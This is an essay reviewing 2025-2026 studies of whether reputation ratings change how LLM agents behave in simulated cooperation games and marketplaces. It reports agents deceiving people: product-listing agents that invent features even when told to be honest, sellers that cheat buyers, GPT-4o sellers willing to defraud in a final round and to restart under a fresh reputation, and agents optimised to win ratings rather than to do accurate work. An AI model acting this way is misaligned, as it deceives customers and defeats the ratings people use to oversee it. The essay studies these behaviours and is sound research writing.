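Hu and colleagues doubt that ratings can discipline an agent. People avoid disgrace partly because it hurts, and social exclusion activates a brain region also involved in physical pain. But a language model's weights, the numbers set in training that shape its answers, stay fixed while it works. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone adds a statement to an agent's context, the text it is working from, saying that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may apologise and promise to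 reform, but the punishment stops affecting it when the context resets.

There is good reason not to expect remorse from an AI agent, but ratings might still change what it does. A chess program doesn't mind losing its queen, but it avoids the loss because it can calculate what would follow. An agent could plan in the same way if it had information that bad ratings would reduce its future work. If it can't, its operator could still replace a configuration that gets bad ratings with one that gets good ones.

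### Games with and without a reputation

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports the tests of RepuNet mentioned earlier. Twenty agents running GPT-4o mini played three games in which each could gain by letting others down. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each, but a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. The other two games involved joining an energy-saving programme and sharing the returns on an investment. After each encounter, the agents described their partner's reputation in words, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to stay in contact. They also assessed their own reputations and could gossip.

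| Version | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in energy saving | Cooperation in investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These are large effects, but some of the difference may come from the prompts. Agents with reputations, unlike the control agents, had to reflect on how others saw them. The researchers also set up some agents in every version to care about the group, so the results don't show what a population of purely selfish agents would do.

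Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, provide better evidence of planning. In their donation game, one agent can pay a cost $c$ to give another a larger benefit $b$. Agents alternate between giving and receiving and never meet the same partner twice, so nobody can return a favour directly. In one version, recipients tell everyone how the donor behaved, and later donors can refuse to help anyone who was selfish. A donor then pays $c$ now for the prospect of receiving $b$ in the next round. With $\delta$ discounting the next round's points, as in Cabral's model, helping can pay when

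$$\delta b \geq c.$$

If help costs 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.2.

The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, never helped without gossip but helped in 69–100% of rounds with it. They mostly stopped helping when the game had a known end, and generally helped more when future points were worth more. This pattern is hard to explain unless the models, whose weights were fixed, were taking future consequences into account. Some of the simpler chat models helped even when they didn't benefit from it.

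The form of the rating also mattered. Cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip with a 1 or 0 and gave the agents no shared rule for which was good. Even with a shared rule, several models cooperated less than they did with gossip. This is a bad sign for public registries, where most ratings are numbers and reviewers don't use the same scale.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, got less encouraging results from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the models play four games and scaled the payoffs so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

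| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single game | 7% |
| New partners, with a record of each partner's recent actions | 32% |
| The same, plus the records of the partner's past partners | 23% |
| The same partner every round | 59% |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts that enforce payments between agents | 80% |

In theory, every arrangement except the single game could sustain full cooperation among selfish players, but the models used the records badly. They reasonably defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected. However, they also cooperated less often with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so an agent in this population could do better with no record than with a good one.

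The gap might arise because CoopEval mixed different models, and its agents often cited uncertainty about what the others would do. The experiments also differed in how much the future counted. Zhu and colleagues valued a point in the next round at 99% of a point today, while each round in CoopEval had a one-in-five chance of being the last. This second difference doesn't seem to explain the gap, because in further tests of the prisoner's dilemma, the reputation arrangements worked better when another round was less likely, whereas planning around future rewards should produce the opposite.

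### What agents do after a bad rating

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write product listings. The agents saw their rivals' listings and some true facts about a real product, and they often invented extra features even when told to be honest. The simulated platform couldn't check these claims. It could only count complaints and lower the seller's rating, which reduced the seller's sales.

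A lower rating alone barely changed how much the agents invented. Lower ratings reduced invention only when each drop triggered a short note telling the agent to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. The note didn't mention honesty. With this note, the invented share of the claims that agents added fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A general request to reflect, sent at the same moments, had no effect.

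The researchers also tested something close to the virtual jail. Without a lasting memory of the note, sellers became more honest while their ratings were falling, then started inventing features again once the ratings recovered. When the system kept the lesson in memory for the rest of the run, the improvement lasted. Hu and colleagues are right that such a memory sits outside the model and can be wiped by an operator, but an operator who wants good ratings has a reason to keep it.

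Yang and colleagues interpret the result as self-interested honesty, but the wording of the note may explain much of it. When they showed the note every round, sellers became honest even if lying carried no penalty. The drop in the rating may therefore have helped mainly by triggering a useful instruction. Explaining in advance how lying, ratings and sales were linked worked less well. The agents often gave sensible reasons for correcting themselves, but they still invented about half of the claims they added.

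Ratings that punish every complaint also hurt honest sellers, because satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints below a threshold $\tau$ and lower the rating by

$$k(1+\lambda r)\max(0, D-\tau),$$

where $D$ is the complaint rate, $r$ is the seller's current reputation, and $k$ and $\lambda$ set the severity. Highly rated sellers lose more per complaint because the model assumes that buyers check their claims less carefully. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under the Beta reputation system and 91% under a strong flat penalty. The threshold leaves room for a little lying, but agents told to exploit it lied far too much and lost their ratings. Better planners might not make that mistake.

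### Replacing badly rated configurations

An operator can respond to ratings even if its agent can't. Suppose customers gradually move to better-earning configurations, so that each one's share of the market grows in proportion to its income:

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{its income}}{\text{average income}}.$$

A careful configuration that starts with the same share as a careless one and earns 10% more each round will outnumber it by about 11 to one after 25 rounds, even if neither learns or feels anything.

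Tewolde and colleagues simulated this process for 1,000 rounds. When agents kept the same partner, the average payoff rose from 59% to 99%. In the single game, it fell from 7% to 2% because defecting paid better and the more cooperative models disappeared. They didn't simulate the reputation arrangements, which didn't fit the method, so the evidence that operators' choices can make ratings work is indirect.

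The fall to 2% also shows the danger of selecting agents by their ratings. An operator who tries 20 translation configurations and keeps the best-rated one may get the most accurate translator, or the one whose mistakes are hardest to notice. If customers check only whether the English reads well, this selection will favour configurations whose mistranslations read fluently.

### Buyers that don't punish cheats

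Ratings can discipline a seller only if buyers act on them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market similar to car repair, in which only the seller knows whether a customer needs a cheap or an expensive fix. Four sellers and four buyers, all running GPT-5.1, dealt with each other for 16 rounds. In some markets the sellers kept the same labels, so buyers could remember which sellers had let them down, while in others the labels changed every round.

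Sellers told to maximise their own payoff almost always planned to give customers the cheap fix, whether or not buyers could recognise them. When buyers could recognise these sellers, the buyers' total fell from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they would have made by buying nothing. When the sellers had no stated goal, recognition raised the buyers' total from $103 to $184 and made sellers slightly more honest. Buyers mostly looked at prices and kept going back to cheap sellers who cheated them. The sellers' instructions mattered much more than their reputations, since those told to maximise everyone's total payoff rarely cheated.

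This was a hard test for reputation, because buyers knew only their own history with each seller and everyone knew when the market would close. But *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) also suggests that language models are poor enforcers, finding that they tend to be too forgiving when judging reputations and can be unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run.

Agents can also be honest for reasons unrelated to ratings. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a market in which sellers running GPT-4o made $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and did, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. A purely selfish seller would have cheated every time, but only about 13% of sales were fraudulent.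 Honest selling in a market with ratings is therefore weak evidence that the ratings caused it, unless sellers cheat more in a similar market without ratings.

### What buying agents pay attention to

A buying agent may accept an offer before comparing reputations. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customers' agents searched for businesses, messaged the businesses' agents and paid for orders. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. If the purchasing agent behaves this way, the translation operator would gain more from replying a second sooner than from another 500 good ratings.

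AI agents use ratings when they are plainly visible. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents and found that better ratings and more reviews made them more likely to choose a product. The size of the effect varied widely between models, and a product's position on the page also had a strong influence. Upgrading a model could change its choices too, so a seller might lose a customer even though nothing about the seller had changed.

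Agents still show these biases. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) measures how much extra an agent will pay because of a marketing cue. If an agent is indifferent between a $12 product with a badge and an otherwise identical $10 product without one, the badge is worth $2. Agents in the study responded to some cues and not others, and the pattern didn't simply match people's. They also strongly favored whichever option came first. Measuring cues in money lets an operator compare the value of a badge with the cost of faking it.

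Buying agents also tend to accept false claims. Yang and colleagues showed four models two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. With a single invented feature, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the false listing at least 95% of the time, and even the model that chose it least often did so 80% of the time. A person who couldn't check the claims might also choose the product with more features, so the result doesn't show that the models are unusually gullible. But a seller who makes fluent false claims can outsell an honest one unless buyers also have a reliable record to consult.

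### A thousand buyers with the same weakness

A bias that does little harm in one buyer can do much more when thousands of buyers share it. Suppose each buyer has a 5% chance of trusting a fake "certified translator" badge. If 1,000 buyers decide independently, about 50 will trust it, and rarely fewer than 30 or more than 70. If all 1,000 use the same model and instructions and see the same listing, they may all decide alike. Usually none of them would then trust the badge, but one time in 20 all 1,000 would.

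The average is 50 in both cases, but the spread is very different. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two buyers' decisions, the standard deviation of the number misled is

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]},$$

where $N$ is the number of buyers and $p$ is each one's chance of being misled. For 1,000 buyers and a 5% chance, this is about 7 with no correlation and 218 with perfect correlation. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 69.

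A dishonest seller can also run the buyers' model privately, test 20 different badges and publish only one that works. If each badge has an independent 5% chance of success, the seller has a 64% chance of finding at least one that wins every buyer. This helps much less against independent buyers, because a badge that works on one may not work on the next.

Using different models should help, but perhaps less than buyers hope, because *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that models respond to cues in partly similar ways. Sales in Erlei and Meub's markets were also much more concentrated than in human experiments with the same set-up. Buyers that make similar judgments would produce this pattern, but so could intense price competition.

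Raters that use the same model can make the same mistakes, which then affect the ratings. If 1,000 companies use one model to choose a translator and check its work, the translator could get 1,000 good ratings for fluent but inaccurate work. The companies would be real, separate and honest, so looking for Sybil attacks wouldn't reveal the problem. A customer should still treat their ratings as closer to one opinion than to 1,000.

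### What the simulations leave out

Most of these simulations don't let an agent escape a bad record by taking a new name, but Lei and colleagues let sellers return with a fresh reputation, a tactic known as whitewashing. In interviews during the simulation, all the GPT-4o sellers said they would sell low-quality goods if the current round were the last, and they chose to start again 63% of the time. However, the question about starting again included the statement that they had many bad reviews for fraud and would find it extremely difficult to attract buyers. The answers therefore show that GPT-4o recognises whitewashing as an option, but not how often it would use it unprompted.

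Agents in these simulations also play for points or simulated money. They are often instructed to maximise their own payoff, whereas a real translation agent is probably instructed to translate accurately. The simulations may therefore make agents look more selfish than they are in ordinary work. The simulations may also miss frauds that are worthwhile only when an operator can keep the money.

None of the simulated markets has a human operator who loses income after a bad rating and decides whether to fix the agent, replace it or abandon its name. Most also last only a few rounds, and the models in the game experiments date from 2025 or earlier. A live experiment could randomly delay some agents' ratings for a month and compare their work with that of agents whose ratings appeared immediately. Checking the work independently would show whether the ratings improved its quality or only made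 the agents better at getting good ratings.
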